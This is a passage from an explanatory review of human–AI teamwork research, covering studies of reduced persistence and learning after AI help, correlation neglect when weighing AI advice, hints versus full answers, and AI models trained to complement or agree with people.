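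The better-member comparison also has limits. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis include a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that measured it may be unusual. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Taking the higher of two noisy averages slightly exaggerates how good the better member is. In some jobs, the AI can't legally or safely act alone, so the comparison that matters is between the team and the person alone.

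The 2024 analysis also leaves out tasks that neither side can do alone. It would therefore exclude kitchens like Forced Coordination, where the two sides need each other most.

### Giving up sooner after easy answers

People in the experiments on social compensation worked harder when they expected little from their teammates. They may work less hard when a teammate always has the answer. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how hard people work once such a teammate is gone.

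Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In the first, participants solved twelve fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given each solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem. They lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, so the researchers treat a skip as a sign of low persistence. The table shows the results for the last three problems in each experiment.

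| Experiment | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2: fractions, with a test beforehand | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3: reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone with the AI could solve that many without understanding fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took beforehand without the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, though it was still significant (p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer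 significant (p = 0.239).

Part of the remaining gap may come from practice. The unaided group had just worked through eleven problems and seen the correct solution after every mistake, while many in the AI group had only asked for answers. That would explain why the AI group solved less, but it less easily explains why they skipped more of the reading questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can manage.

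The experiments had low stakes and measured effort after the AI was gone, so they can't show how hard people work alongside an AI teammate. They still matter for an agent estimating $p$, the partner's chance of doing her part unaided. If the agent stops helping and she gives up at once, it may conclude that she lacks the ability when she has only lost patience.

### What people can do after the help stops

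Random assignment makes groups alike on average in ability and motivation, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the help one group received. Without random assignment, people who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their results.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised mathematics with only notes and textbooks. A second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat program, and a third had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards for learning.

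GPT Base, the unrestricted AI, improved students' results during practice. But once they had to work alone, students who had used it got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, another version of the paper. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising.

Professionals learning something new show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. They randomly gave some of the developers an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower (Cohen's $d = 0.738$, p = 0.010) and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin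 think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Doctors already know how to examine patients without AI, so studying them could show whether people lose an ability they once had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) gives figures from a 2025 observational study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. Getting used to AI may have made the doctors less watchful, but other things may also have changed, such as the mix of patients or which examinations were done without AI. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

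Partial randomisation can also be misleading. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last stage, compared with 3.86 for those who didn't. The researchers randomised the cost of help, but participants chose whether to ask for it, and slower solvers may have asked more often.

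| Study | What chance decided | Result without AI | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Which kind of AI, if any | 17% lower grades after unrestricted AI | Unrestricted access lowered later results |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | Whether AI was available | 17% lower quiz scores | Access reduced learning of a new library |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | Whether AI was available | 6 to 17 points fewer problems solved | Access lowered results minutes later |
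| Logic puzzles | The cost of asking for AI | 11% slower among those who asked | People who seek help later do worse, for whatever reason |
| Colonoscopy | Nothing | Detection down from 28.4% to 22.4% | Unassisted detection fell, for whatever reason |

The studies with the strongest designs show people failing to learn, or doing worse within minutes. The evidence that people lose an established skill over months comes from the weakest design. In the earlier worked example, if the agent takes over, failing to learn would mean that the partner's $p$ stays at 0.15 instead of rising, and losing skill would mean that it falls by 0.03 a round. The experiments mainly support the first effect.

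Field data may also be inconclusive. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts practise in a style consistent with AI help. It rules out two other explanations but cautions that this doesn't establish AI as the cause.

Some studies found that AI help did no harm or was beneficial. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI gave immediate help and people's skills neither fell nor improved afterwards. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports a randomised study of 274 people in which mathematics hints written by ChatGPT produced significant learning gains compared with no help.

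*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, also reports a sizeable average benefit ($g = 0.609$). Because quasi-experiments don't fully randomise which students use AI, this figure is weaker evidence that AI caused the benefit. The benefit was much larger for students who were good at managing their own learning (0.863) than for those who weren't (0.284), so the partners who most need help may learn the least from it.

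These results are compatible with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found, because their trial also suggests that the kind of help matters. Unlike a hint, a full answer may leave the student with nothing to work out.

### When two opinions share the same evidence

A person can know exactly how accurate an AI is and still give its advice the wrong weight. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

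In one of their examples, a disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it on independent evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this would believe the chance was 83.1% and might start treatment.

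Their general model concerns estimating an unknown number. Let $k_0$ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, $k_p$ that of the person's information and $k_a$ that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If she ignores the overlap, her average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{K} + \frac{2\lambda k_a}{K^2}, \qquad K = k_0 + k_p + k_a.$$

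The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent. The second is the error added by their overlap, which is zero when $\lambda = 0$.

Suppose the information comes in equally good clues. The person has three, and prior knowledge is worth another three. If each clue has a precision of one-third, her error when working alone is 0.50. The table applies the formula to three AIs.

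| The AI's clues | Clues the person also has | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 0.375 |

The first AI's only clue is one she already has. She counts it twice, so her error rises from 0.50 alone to 0.55 with the AI. The second AI adds one new clue, and together they do better than either alone, though she gets only about a quarter of the possible improvement. With the third AI, she does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would by itself, which is the average pattern in both meta-analyses.

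Correlation neglect can therefore make people rely on an AI too much or too little. She gives too much weight to the first AI, whose advice she should ignore, and too little to the third, whose five clues include all of hers.

Amin and colleagues prove that a weak AI makes a person like this worse only if more than half of its information overlaps with hers. They also show that the team can't beat both members when the overlap is above

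$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k_p}{2(k_0 + k_p)},$$

which is three-quarters in the clue example. As the AI gets stronger, it eventually does best alone. This follows entirely from her mistake, because a person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI. The practical advice is to train AI systems to predict what people miss, and to show people which parts of the advice are new to them.

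These results come from a model in which the person knows how accurate the AI is and misjudges only the overlap, but real people may misjudge both. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real jobs to later work. They do cite an experiment in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances because the radiologists combined the information badly.

### Thinking first, hints and handing work back

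An interface can ask people to form their own view before it shows them the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think about advice before accepting it. Amin and colleagues mention it as a response to experiments in which explaining the AI's answers didn't reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it.

The prompt takes time on every decision, including those where the AI was right. Under the checking rule above, it is worthwhile only if her own thinking catches enough mistakes. With $e = 0.05$, $L = 10$ and a cost of 0.3, she has to catch at least 60% of them, and more if she also overturns some right answers. That may be realistic for people who classify birds well, but it is less likely for people who spot fake reviews barely better than chance. Thinking first also doesn't tell her whether the AI used the same evidence, so it won't fix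 correlation neglect.

In the 2026 meta-analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), but the 2024 analysis found no such effect. The 2026 result doesn't show that explanations reduce over-reliance, because if an AI is usually right, explanations that persuade people to accept all its answers will also raise their scores.

Giving a partner answers is closer to taking over than giving hints, which is a form of assisting. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% had asked for hints or clarification. Once they no longer had the AI, the hint group solved 76% of the problems, about the same as people who never had AI, and the answer group solved 65%. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked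 for hints may simply have been keener to learn.

The GPT Tutor group in the school trial is better evidence because the trial assigned the safeguards at random. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* similarly concludes that AI mentoring can help students manage their own learning if its rules forbid it from giving answers.

Hints probably slow people down at first. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI users and sorted them into six patterns. In three patterns, people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking only conceptual questions or requesting explanations. These groups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz and took 22 to 24 minutes on the tasks, while the fastest group averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. But people chose their own pattern, and each average comes from only a handful of people.

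Gradual withdrawal means reducing help step by step as the partner improves. Bastani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested people after access to the AI had ended, but neither study compared ending access suddenly with ending it gradually. A direct test would give two groups the same total amount of help, withdraw it suddenly from one and gradually from the other, then measure both groups' performance a week later.

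The one-round example gives a rough idea of how much output such a schedule would lose. When $p$ is 0.5, a round in which the partner works alone yields 1.40 jobs, compared with 1.45 when the agent assists. An agent that handed back one round in ten would lose only 0.005 jobs a round on average, and it would regularly see what she can do unaided. When $p$ is 0.15, each unaided round yields 1.05 jobs, compared with 1.30 when the agent takes over, which is five times the loss. The agent therefore loses less if it starts handing work back once she is halfway competent. The planned withholding of advice described earlier is meant to preserve her attention rather than her skill.

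A team can also avoid having to weigh advice by dividing the work so that the person and the AI each make their own decisions. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams that divided the task performed better relative to their better member than teams that didn't (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had only three experiments with divided tasks, and their average effect was positive but non-significant ($g = 0.22$). Vaccaro and colleagues call their 2026 comparisons exploratory because the tasks that researchers chose to divide may differ in other ways from those they didn't.

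### An AI that agrees when people are sure

To correct people's errors, an AI has to disagree with them, but people may stop listening to one that disagrees too often. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, by Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), builds this tension into a simple rule for how a person uses advice. If she is confident, she follows her own judgement. If she is unsure, she follows the AI with probability

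$$r = 1 - (\text{share of her confident decisions in which the AI disagrees}).$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a person is confident in half of all cases, and that she is right in 90% of those and 50% of the rest. She keeps her own answer when she is confident. One AI is right in 80% of the cases where she is unsure, but disagrees with her in 40% of the cases where she is confident. When unsure, she follows it 60% of the time, and the team is right in 79% of all cases. A second AI always agrees with her when she is confident, but is right in only 55% of the cases where she is unsure. When unsure, she always follows it, and the team is right in 72.5% of all cases. With an AI that always agreed with her when she was confident and was right in 80% of the cases where she was unsure, the team would be right in 85% of all cases if she always followed it when unsure.

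The adaptive ensemble is an attempt to build such an AI from two models. The researchers train one to reproduce people's judgements in cases where people tend to be confident, and the other to be correct in cases where they tend to be unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to measure the person's confidence.

The researchers tested it on 4,054 pictures of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the person's decisions using the rule above and data from a pilot study with real people. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

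| Kind of AI | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned: trained to agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary: trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The aligned model's team did worse than the person alone. She came to trust the model because it agreed with her when she was sure, and she then relied too much on its poor advice about dog breeds. The complementary model was no more accurate than the aligned one, but its team did nine points better because it was right where she needed help.

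The team with the adaptive ensemble was the most accurate, six points above the team with the standard AI. But the ensemble alone was right 82.6% of the time, and adding a person lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points. Adding a person to the standard AI lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the ensemble's team fell further short of its better member.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from earning trust. The ensemble was nearly 13 points more accurate than the standard AI to begin with, partly because the researchers stopped training each single model at about the level of human accuracy to leave the person something to contribute. They didn't test an equally accurate single model. The simulated person also followed the rule the ensemble was designed for, so the experiment can't show whether real people would respond this way.

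If real people responded like this, their trust would be poorly calibrated. Under the rule, $r$ depends only on how often the AI agrees with the person when she is confident, so she would follow an ensemble just as readily if it gave worse advice when she was unsure.

The model that gains this trust also copies her confident mistakes. Under the rule this does no harm, because she would have ignored any disagreement anyway. But a real person might have checked again if the AI had disagreed, and correlation neglect would make its agreement seem like independent confirmation. In the invented example, she is confident and wrong in 5% of all cases, and the AI would agree with her in every one of them.
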